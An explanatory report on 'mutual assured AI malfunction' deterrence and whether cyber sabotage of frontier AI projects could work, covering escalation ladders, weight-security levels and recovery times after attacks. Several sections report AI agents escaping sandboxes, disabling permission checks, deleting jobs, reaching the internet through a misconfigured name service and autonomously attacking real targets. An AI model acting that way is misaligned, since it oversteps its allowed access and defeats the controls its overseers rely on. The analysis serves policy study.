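# Cyber sabotage as the first step in mutual assured AI malfunction, and what its critics say

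## The proposal and the place of cyber attacks in it

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposed system of deterrence between states that build advanced artificial intelligence. A state seeking dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking if possible and by missile if not, and this expectation is meant to keep it from trying. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed the idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, also covers keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening a country's own AI industry. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

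The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power dared to strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. Hendrycks himself says the likeness is limited. MAIM threatens a computing project, and hacking is meant to be the main way of carrying out that threat. Much of the dispute about the proposal is over whether hacking can fill that role.

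### What there is to sabotage

A frontier AI project, one that trains models at or near the best in the world, consists of a data centre and a set of files. The data centre houses many thousands of specialised chips, wired together so they can work on a single calculation. The largest sites draw as much electricity as a city, sometimes from a power plant next door. Nearly all of it becomes heat, so the cooling has to run whenever the chips do.

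The calculation is a training run, in which software spends weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model does its tasks well. Anyone who copies the file of weights and has enough chips can run the model. Hardware fails often at this scale, so engineers regularly save a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint. After a fault, they go back to the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since.

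AI development also depends on surprisingly few researchers. In early 2025, Hendrycks estimated that OpenAI had about 200. They decide what to train and how, and much of what they know isn't recorded in any file.

An attacker could target hardware or files, and the losses would differ greatly. A ruined transformer or a hall of burnt-out chips has to be replaced from a factory, while a corrupted file may set the project back only an afternoon if somebody notices and a clean checkpoint exists.

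### Why a rival would want to stop a project

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the threat that one state's superintelligence would pose to its rivals. If the state loses control of the system, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to the others. Rivals therefore have a reason to intervene beforehand, and even a government that doesn't fear runaway AI has this reason if it believes the other state might succeed.

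"Dictate terms" is a strong claim when the rivals have nuclear weapons. In his launch post, *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, Hendrycks concedes that a monopoly on power would probably require undermining mutual assured destruction. He calls this a high bar but thinks there are ways to do it. In the podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025), *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, he mentions AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that a navy could find the other side's nuclear submarines, and weapons research that produces a working missile defence. Both would weaken a state's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

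The main fear in "Superintelligence Strategy" is the speed of the final stage of AI development, an "intelligence recursion" in which fully autonomous AIs do AI research and design their successors. In the podcast, Hendrycks uses rough numbers to compare the 200 researchers with 100,000 copies of an AI that does AI research really well, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. A rival that was a few months behind at the start of the recursion might be unable to catch up by the end. The recursion is therefore the paper's main example of a red line, an act that a state declares, or at least hints, will trigger its response.

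The premise is open to dispute. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that capabilities may grow without a sudden jump, that a trailing state could steal the leader's model weights, and that nuclear forces might be hardened enough to survive whatever the leader's AI can do. If they are right, rivals have less reason for sabotage. But the rest of the proposal requires only that a capable government be afraid enough to act, even if its fear is mistaken.

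### The ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of hostile acts from mild to severe, each act being a rung. *Superintelligence Strategy* has five:

1. Espionage. The rival finds out what the project is doing and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, so that the finished model disappoints and the damage looks like an ordinary fault. The authors' comparison is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
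3. Overt cyber attacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or on a nearby power plant. The target can see that somebody has attacked it.
4. Kinetic strikes, which is to say physical attacks such as a missile hitting the data centre.
5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or climbs the escalation ladders that already exist between the two states.

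*Superintelligence Strategy* calls any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack. The first step on its escalation ladder is espionage, which leaves the project intact. Covert sabotage damages the project, and overt cyberattacks do so without concealment. Kinetic strikes use explosives instead of code and may kill people, and broader hostilities extend the conflict beyond the AI project. The line between cyberattacks and kinetic strikes is not sharp, since a digital attack on a cooling system can also wreck hardware.

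Cyber sabotage is the first step on this ladder that does damage, though espionage comes before it. It covers two rungs, one covert and one overt. The covert rung, the lower of the two, also includes acts that aren't hacking in the usual sense, such as a blackmailed engineer tampering with a model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report that describes a "Threat of Sabotage" regime of which MAIM is one version, has a shorter ladder. It begins with cyber attacks and the poisoning of models, and in more extreme cases goes on to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Spying isn't a rung on that ladder, though the report does make visibility into the other side's work a condition of stability.

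Theft of model weights doesn't fit well into either scheme. It looks like espionage, and the victim still has its model afterwards. Yet a defender of MAIM, commenting beneath the article by Wildeford and Delaney, says it is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. By that reasoning, almost any successful spying on a leading project would count as an attack on it. That definition is very broad, and in this report "sabotage" means causing damage.

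### The authors' case for cyber attacks

The proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on "the relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project". In the launch post, Hendrycks argues that big data centres are easy to find and target. He adds that many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival states, and many others would never get a security clearance. He also says that trying to secure a company against a superpower would take years and a great deal of money, and the company would fall behind its competitors meanwhile. In the podcast with Frazier and colleagues, he calls the United States "basically an open book" and says that a single unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack would let China read nearly everything at the leading companies.

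Most of this evidence is about spying. Reading a company's messages can help a saboteur, but even if that is easy, stopping a training run may not be.

The authors advise governments to expand their arsenal of cyber attacks against AI projects so that they don't have to resort to physical attacks, which the authors call "likely unnecessary". Hendrycks says more bluntly in the podcast that the United States should develop cyber attacks on data centres and the power plants around them, because this makes the deterrent more credible and leaves kinetic strikes "pretty needless". In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three authors also call for the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities.

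They also value some of these attacks for being hard to detect. The outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without interference, so a disappointing model needn't arouse suspicion. Unlike a missile strike, some attacks would leave few signs of intrusion and could, in their words, disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout".

Cyber attacks are attractive as a first step because they cost little and are hard to notice, and they greatly reduce the need for the more severe steps that follow. One reader, commenting under the launch post, complained that the paper and the podcasts used cyber attacks as their central example throughout, when other means would matter more. The reader is right about the emphasis. The paper includes missiles, but presents them as an option that good hacking should make unnecessary.

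### Sabotage and the threat of sabotage

One sentence in the paper's summary changed between versions, and the change bears on what cyber attacks are for. In the text that Hendrycks posted at the launch, states seeking to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". A later version of the paper says they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence". The new wording describes a threat instead of an act and narrows the target from any competing project to a destabilizing one. The paper's abstract, however, still describes rivals meeting a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* says rivals would "threaten or employ" sabotage, and adds that the threat alone could be enough.

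A state that only wants to wreck a rival's project needs an attack that works, preferably one the rival never finds out about. Deterrence, however, requires the rival to know in advance that an attack would come and to believe that it would succeed.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens penalties that go beyond the act itself. Wildeford and Delaney give an example of each. A country that fears sabotage could harden its AI projects so that attacks on them would probably fail, or it could commit beforehand to massive retaliation against anyone who tried.

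MAD works by punishment. The missiles that fly back do nothing to undo the first strike; they only make it ruinous for the side that launched it. MAIM on its lower rungs works mostly by denial, because the threat is that a state will spend a fortune on superintelligence and not get it. Punishment enters properly at the top of the ladder, where the attacker threatens things unrelated to AI. (The authors blur this a little in TIME, where they want Washington to make clear that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation".)

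A nuclear threat can deter even a target that thinks it has a fair chance of escaping, because the harm would be so great if it were wrong. A threat to hack a training run, however, would deter little if the target believed that the attack would fail or that it could repair the damage in a week.

### What the cyber step has to do

The authors nowhere list the conditions under which cyber sabotage could carry this load, but their claims imply five.

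1. It has to get in. The attacker must reach systems that matter, inside a project whose owner may well be expecting the attempt.
2. It has to cause lasting delay. One of the authors, answering Wildeford and Delaney in a comment, says that an intelligence recursion would likely take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it in that time. An interruption of a few days would hardly change the outcome.
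3. It has to stay limited. Hendrycks wants sabotage to be "surgical" and worries about power plants that also supply cities, which is why the paper advises states to build data centres in remote places.
4. It has to be understood. The target must grasp that this was an attack, roughly who was behind it and what would make it stop, and must not mistake it for the opening of a war.
5. It has to make strikes unnecessary. If an attacker that has tried hacking still feels it must reach for missiles, the cyber step has only postponed the danger, and may have added to it.

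These demands conflict. Covert sabotage causes little diplomatic fallout because the target doesn't recognise it, but for the same reason it can't serve as much of a warning. An overt attack on a power supply is easier to recognise as a warning, and the damage may be harder to repair, but it is also more likely to hurt bystanders and provoke retaliation in kind. It therefore isn't enough to show that each demand could be met by some cyber attack, because an attack that meets one may do badly on another.

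### The critics

Criticism began in the month of publication. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered some of it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Five critiques matter most for the cyber sabotage step.

The earliest commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), was published by the policy research organisation RAND on 13 March 2025. It assessed MAIM as an analogue of nuclear deterrence and considered what it would mean for policy. Building on that commentary, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyber attacks alone would stop a determined project and think that fear of escalation could deter the saboteur instead. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, Abecassis asks what would have to change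 for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states must be able to see how far a rival has got before they can threaten it at the right moment.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are the least hostile of the five. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they treat mutual deterrence as an alternative to an AI race and say it would slow both sides down. They worry that if AI projects become very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missiles alone. They call this situation dangerously unstable, because a state that wanted to uphold deterrence might have to fire on a data centre and risk nuclear escalation.

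## Whether attackers can get into a defended AI project

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the danger of a deterrent that rests on missiles alone, which arises only if hackers can't get into AI projects. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that hackers can. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, divides the problems of AI policy into "tame" ones, which have clear boundaries, and "wicked" ones, which don't. It classes preparing cyber attacks on data centres as tame, and setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching the rival as the wicked part of deterrence. It also classes patching known flaws in developers' computers as tame, which implies that some of the defender's work is easy too.

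In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that entry would be easy because security at most laboratories was "remarkably lax", enough for a well-resourced state to get at their information. They also said the supply chains for the best AI chips were fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. The original paper adds that insiders could tamper with the model, the training data or even a chip factory.

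This evidence is uneven. Lax protection of information mostly helps spies, as the previous section noted. Blocking a supply chain is not really hacking, and it holds up future data centres without stopping the chips already in use. Insiders are the most worrying, because they already have the access that a hacker would need to gain.

A laboratory could close many of these gaps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as Hendrycks did at the launch, that doing so soon "would trade off heavily with competitiveness". They add that the threat of sabotage has some effect even if no attack comes, because the rival has to spend on defence what it would otherwise spend on research.

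That reply assumes that competitors will keep skimping on security. If a scare or a government order makes all the leading laboratories tighten security at once, none will lose much ground to the others, although all may lose ground to a foreign rival that ignores security.

### Stealing a model and stopping one

Most public discussion of AI security is about the theft of weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* puts stolen weights on the same rung of its example ladder as covert attacks on a training run, but the two tasks are quite different. A thief has to find the weights and get several terabytes out unnoticed, whereas a saboteur only has to change something or switch it off. The target may be a power supply that has no connection to the machines holding the weights.

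Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls that protect the weights of its Claude models. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes a large theft slow and easy to notice but does almost nothing against an attacker who wants to corrupt a file in place. Other controls help against both theft and sabotage: a second employee must approve access to the weights, staff devices run only approved software, and barriers separate more sensitive networks from less sensitive ones. None of the ten controls concerns electricity or cooling.

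Some precautions against sabotage can even increase the risk of theft. Keeping spare copies of a model in several places helps a developer recover from sabotage, but it also gives a thief more places to steal the model from.

An accident at Anthropic shows that disrupting an AI project may take little once something has the right access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes the accident in a security blogger's reading of the company's second such report. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of this, so the company found out from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but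 the company has no record to check. New controls would very likely have blocked the bypass of the permission checks.

No outsider was involved, and an outsider would first have needed that employee's access. But the employee destroyed a good deal of work without having to get past the protections around the weights.

### Five levels of security

The usual yardstick comes from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system could probably keep from stealing its weights:

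1. SL1 stops amateurs.
2. SL2 stops a single professional hacker, or a group that attacks many targets and has no special interest in this one.
3. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. SL4 stops most of the standard operations of the leading state hacking agencies.
5. SL5 stops most of the operations to which the most capable of those agencies give top priority.

The step from SL4 to SL5 is very large. For SL4, Nevo and colleagues imagine an attack by about a hundred skilled people working for a year with $10 million. For SL5, they imagine a thousand people with several years, up to $1 billion, and access that a state has built up over decades. To withstand such an attack, a company would have to keep its weights on a completely isolated network, inspect its devices routinely and disable most communication in the hardware itself. Nevo and colleagues thought this would take years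 and the help of national security agencies.

Under MAIM, the attacking state fears for its survival, so it would presumably give the attack top priority. That makes SL5 the relevant level, and no laboratory has reached it. Anthropic's protections for its stronger models are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies. The February report excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable means, and sophisticated insiders. These protections correspond roughly to SL3, but fall short of it on insiders. The August report kept the same limits, and according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry stop one level below the top. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy names SL4 and recommends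 protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

These admissions go against the interests of those who made them, and they are better evidence for the premise than anything Hendrycks and Khoja offered in 2025. But they concern theft. The RAND scale wasn't built to grade resistance to sabotage, so a project could reach SL5 while drawing its power from an ordinary substation.

### What the laboratories changed in 2026

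OpenAI rebuilt much of its security in the second half of 2026 because its own models had escaped. In July, during a test of hacking ability, the models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The next month, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had responded by isolating risky workloads more strictly, removing shared services that might be vulnerable and cutting back the permissions that accounts hold all the time. By October it was taking frontier training offline altogether, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

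OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's safeguards for AI models in development. A detailed summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three barriers around a model in training. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors all use of frontier models in research and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

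These measures are meant to contain a model, but some would also keep out a foreign agency. A cluster with no route to the internet is harder to reach from the internet, and accounts with fewer permissions are less useful to whoever steals them. OpenAI says it designed the network so that an attacker who compromises one workload or service can't reach the internet or other internal networks without a further break-in. That should hold whether the attacker is a model or a person.

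Even if OpenAI trains a new model offline, employees use it after the research stage outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, the internal Slack, the source code and company infrastructure. OpenAI itself calls this a large change in risk. Hendrycks used Slack as his example of an easy way in, and keeping the training cluster offline doesn't secure Slack. Isolation also doesn't stop an engineer with authorized access or protect the cooling system. The automatic halts may even help a saboteur a little, since a system that stops whenever something looks wrong is easier to interrupt with a false alarm.

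OpenAI has also found weaknesses in the barriers by setting its strongest models to attack them. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. A good state hacking team might have found some of the same weaknesses, but these agents had the considerable advantage of starting from the inside.

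Anthropic's most visible measure was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and usually very long stage of a training run, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Better weight security protects against theft, but how much it would hinder sabotage depends on the controls chosen, which the announcement does not specify. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded outside evaluators. Amodei wants such evaluators to have access like that of employees, which may improve oversight but gives a foreign intelligence service more people to approach.

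These events allow a rough test of Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about the cost of security. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused some training for two weeks, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold, and monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Security is therefore expensive, as Hendrycks and Khoja said, but two leading laboratories accepted that expense within a few months of each other, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition makes such spending prohibitive.

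How much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining is uncertain. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and had other work for its chips. There is also no public evidence that the pause has so far protected the company against a determined state, and achieving that could require giving up much more.

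### Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender

AI has become very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In capture-the-flag contests, entrants break into deliberately flawed systems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate in these contests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. By August 2026, the company thought its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", the top category of hacking ability in its safety framework.

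Contests are artificial, and the evidence from live systems is more troubling. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, the models acted on their own against real targets in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, but it picked the wrong project. Laboratories use a lot of open-source software, so this kind of attack could reach them without having to get through their own defences.

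This evidence shows that AI can attack, but not whether it helps attackers more than defenders, because owners can also use it to find and repair flaws. They have the source code and can test openly and around the clock. OpenAI is investing in models that test its boundaries continuously, and expects models to "soon drive most security work". Defenders have also had the best models first. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to an invited group that secures critical software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, people used weaker Claude models in every case but one, which involved copying a model's abilities. This is somewhat reassuring about criminals, but less so about states, which may have their own models. ai.rud.is also considers GLM-5.3, which anyone can get, as capable as Mythos 5.

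Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent. Its computing is spreading across providers with uneven security, models are improving faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes off legitimate ways of learning from its models. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise think attackers have a strong advantage in cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, which includes power plants.

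AI will probably help attackers most against a project's surroundings, such as a power company with old equipment or a small supplier with few security staff. It will probably help the defender most in the training cluster, where the owner has skilled people, plenty of chips and an excellent model. This is awkward for MAIM, whose targets are by definition the projects closest to superintelligence. Such a project would probably have better AI for defence than the trailing rival has for attack, and the gap would be widest during an intelligence recursion, when the rival most wants to get in. This advantage depends on the owner being able to trust the model, which was itself the intruder at OpenAI in July.

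### What happens when the defender notices

Unlike a missile that misses, a hacking operation that is discovered can make later attempts harder. Hacking usually depends on something the defender doesn't know about, such as an unpatched flaw, a stolen password or a disloyal employee. Once the defender finds it, they can patch the flaw, cancel the password or dismiss the employee. If the flaw is in widely used software, its maker can also fix it for every other customer, and the attacker may lose access to targets that have nothing to do with AI. The investigation may also uncover other intrusions.

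In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. They could use that model for roughly two weeks. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

The other was at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent in training used a misconfigured name service, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person was looking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

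Neither intruder was a state, and neither tried very hard to hide. A state agency would stay hidden longer, and the two weeks before Anthropic noticed would be long enough for some kinds of damage. Closing one route doesn't close the others, as OpenAI found when the September leak followed the July and August repairs. An agency with several ways in prepared could lose one and carry on, but it would have fewer left and the target would now be looking for them. It therefore has good reason to save its access for when it matters most, though waiting gives the defender more chances to find that access.

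### Projects with a state behind them

The laboratories above are companies, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI projects would stay vulnerable once a state backed them. A government can vet staff, guard sites, inspect suppliers and lend the project its intelligence services, which is similar to the help RAND thought SL5 would need. It can also order all its companies to tighten security at once, or merge them, so that no domestic competitor gains from neglecting it.

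The foreign competitor remains, however. Under the definition of a race in *Against racing to AGI*, a racing state has reason to avoid anything that slows its own development. Strict security slows development, so a government in a great hurry might accept the same weaknesses that companies accept now.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reply that an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a desert compound would need Chinese nationals for a large fraction of its top researchers. Building the data centre underground would protect it from missiles but take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers would still be a danger. Rivals could also sabotage the project during construction, before most of its defences existed. There is a precedent in Stuxnet, which got into Iran's government-run enrichment programme even though the site was guarded and its control systems weren't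 on the internet.

Stuxnet shows that state backing and isolation aren't enough by themselves to keep attackers out, but it is only one case, and it predates defenders that use AI to search their own systems for flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt is reasonable if the defending state has had years to prepare. A top-priority operation could probably get into a leading laboratory in late 2026. But MAIM requires the attacker to be able to get in on the day a recursion starts, perhaps years later, against a government that also knows about the proposal.

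## How long a successful attack would delay the project

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects "for some years", until states have a deterrence regime that they can verify. A shorter delay might be enough for a trailing rival. According to Amodei's announcement, as quoted by StanislavKrym, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays a project by at least six months. A delay of that length could therefore close much of the gap, though two weeks would be too short.

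In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis expects cyber sabotage of an AI project to cause "only a slowdown". Developers watch training closely, so they will probably notice if attackers spoil a model, and they can go back to an earlier version. Attackers who target the hardware face machines of different makes, in different places, run by different operators, who can cut the power before the damage reaches every machine. Abecassis and the defenders of MAIM both reason mostly from general features of AI development, and neither side bases its case on measured recovery times at large AI clusters.

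### A spoiled training run

During pretraining, developers regularly measure how well the model predicts text. If an attacker scrambles part of the weights, its prediction error jumps, probably within hours. Engineers stop the run, look for the cause, load the last checkpoint from before the jump and resume training, as they do after a hardware fault. After sabotage, they also have to find out how the attacker got in so they can prevent another attack.

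Abecassis concedes that developers may not notice an attack at once, but thinks they can still go back to the last good version. That is right, although they lose more work the longer they take to notice. In an invented example, an attacker corrupts a 90-day training run on day 40. The developer finds the fault on day 50, spends two days on repairs and resumes from the day-40 checkpoint. The run finishes on day 102, 12 days late, because ten days of training were wasted and repairs took two more. To delay the project by six months, the attacker would need about 15 such attacks, and the developer would learn more about how the attacker works after each one.

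As long as a clean checkpoint survives, the delay depends heavily on how long the attack goes undiscovered, but not on the date of the attack. In the table, the attack always happens on day 40 and repair always takes two days, so only the time until discovery changes the delay.

| Developer finds the fault on | Days lost with a clean checkpoint | Attacks needed for six months | Days lost with no clean checkpoint |
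|---|---|---|---|
| Day 41 | 3 | 60 | 43 |
| Day 50 | 12 | 15 | 52 |
| Day 70 | 32 | 6 | 72 |
| Day 90 | 52 | 4 | 92 |
| Day 180 | 142 | 2 | 182 |

Covert damage becomes serious in this example when it stays hidden for about a month. By then the attacker needs only a handful of successes, which a patient intelligence agency might manage. The last column applies if the developer has kept no copy from before day 40 and must start over. Checkpoints of a large model take up a lot of storage, so a developer may well delete old ones. In the bottom row, the developer has used the finished model for three months before finding the fault, and a single attack delays the project by six months.

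A developer who knows that something is wrong, but not when it started, can search the old checkpoints by testing the middle one and then repeatedly halving the range. With one checkpoint a day, six tests are enough to search 50 days. This works only if some test reliably reveals the fault.

Hendrycks and his co-authors are counting on faults that tests don't reveal and that the developer blames on bad luck. This is compatible with what Abecassis says about close monitoring, because measurements that would reveal crude damage might miss subtle damage. But damage too slight to measure may also be too slight to matter, since a model slightly worse than planned is hardly a setback for a project that will train another in a few months. To delay the project, covert sabotage has to spoil something the developer needs but doesn't measure, or spoil the whole model badly enough to waste the run without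 prompting an investigation.

The two days for repairs may be too optimistic. When one of OpenAI's agents got online in September 2026, the company halted its frontier training for eleven days. If the developer in the example were cautious and stopped everything for eleven days to investigate, it would lose 21 days to each attack instead of 12, and nine attacks would add up to six months.

### Days lost in a run and days lost to the project

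Losing 12 days of a training run may delay the whole project by less than 12 days, because researchers can continue experiments, improve their existing models and use those models to help with the work.

An estimate from December 2026 gives some idea of how large the difference could be. After Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, the forecasting group AI Futures Project entered the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the model the delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. By this estimate, delaying pretraining by 42 days set the project back by about a fifteenth of that time. At the same rate, the 12-day delay in the example would set it back by less than a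 day.

The same model gives very different results for a recurring delay. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They consider even four months small, and explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But the postponement is longer than the wait, whereas the one-off pretraining delay shrank to a few days. This suggests that interfering with every new model would delay a project far more than ruining one run, though the saboteur would have to gain access each time.

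Anthropic's delay is only roughly comparable to an attack, mainly because Anthropic chose it. The company could plan ahead and give its staff and chips other work, and it lost no completed training. A saboteur would pick the worst moment, and an attack on a whole data centre would also stop the experiments that continued during Anthropic's delay. Sabotage could therefore do much more damage than the estimate implies. The delay may also last longer than six weeks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

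The attacker's task also looks harder because a government that feared American superintelligence would have to hold back OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. If it stopped only the leader, the runner-up might build superintelligence a few months later.

### Interrupted power or cooling

Operators notice a power cut at once. The chips stop and lose what is in their working memory, but the checkpoints survive in storage. When the power returns, engineers restart the machines and resume from the last checkpoint. The project loses the time taken by the outage and the restart, plus the work done since the last checkpoint, which may be only a few hours' worth. A cooling failure has much the same effect if the chips slow down or switch off before they overheat.

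A blackout in April 2021 at Natanz, the Iranian enrichment plant that Stuxnet had attacked more than a decade earlier, shows how an outage can do lasting damage. David Albright, founder of the Institute for Science and International Security, told The Intercept (2021) that power is easy to restore even when electrical equipment is damaged, so enrichment could have resumed quickly. He suspected that the saboteurs were targeting the centrifuges, which have to slow down gradually. If the backup power fails too, they vibrate and can break apart.

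An abrupt loss of power harms computer chips much less than it harms machines with rotors. To stop a data centre for months, an attacker would have to wreck equipment that is slow to replace, such as large transformers or cooling pumps, or disable the chips' protections and make the chips overheat. Either would require much deeper access than causing a blackout.

### Damaged hardware

If an attack destroys chips, the operators will soon see that machines have failed, even if they don't yet know why. They can remove the broken ones and continue from a checkpoint on the rest, so the run slows down roughly in proportion to the number of chips lost. In the invented 90-day run, with 50 days to go, losing 11% of the chips would extend the remaining work to about 56 days, a delay of six. Losing half would extend it to 100 days. To delay the run by six months, the attacker would have to destroy nearly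 four fifths of the chips, and the developer would have to find no replacements.

Wildeford and Delaney expect that a state would find ways to continue after an attack. They point out that it can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training to another one or spread it over several. Rebuilding a very large site could easily take longer than six months, so the option of moving supports their argument better. A developer with a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere and a second cluster of similar size could resume within days or weeks, though it would have to displace whatever that cluster was doing before. Using different makes of chip protects against a single piece of malware, but it makes moving harder because engineers also have to adapt the software.

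### Where the figure of 11% comes from

Abecassis writes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. The number most likely comes from Albright's institute. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found from international nuclear inspectors' quarterly reports that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had at most 8,692 installed at the time, which gives 11.5%. According to TradeArabia's *Iran atom work goes on despite Stuxnet damage* (2011), the institute later used a round total of 9,000, which gives 11.1%.

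So the figure is the number of machines replaced divided by the number installed. It is uncertain how many machines Stuxnet broke. Albright and colleagues called it a reasonable explanation for the damage, but they couldn't confirm that the plant had the type of equipment the malware targeted. Iran's centrifuges also broke without sabotage, at rates of up to 10% a year. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka 2013) considers the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the worm may even have benefited Iran on balance.

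It is also unclear how many centrifuges Stuxnet could have affected. The visible damage was concentrated in one unit of 2,952 centrifuges, and a loss of 1,000 would be about a third of that unit. Iran bought its equipment from many suppliers, and Albright and colleagues thought other units might have had parts that the malware didn't act on. This supports Abecassis's point that varied hardware limits an attack, but the 11% figure may then badly understate the damage malware does to the machines it can reach.

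Stuxnet's makers also wanted it to stay hidden. It worked in short bursts, weeks apart, and disabled the warnings that would have alerted the operators. Albright and colleagues concluded that it had failed if it was meant to destroy all the centrifuges quickly, but may have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number without detection. An attacker who didn't mind discovery could perhaps have broken more before somebody switched the plant off.

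Production is a better measure of delay than broken machines, and it supports Abecassis's argument. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing and then held steady, although it stayed far below the machines' designed capacity. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, which also cites the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet caused a temporary slowdown at best.

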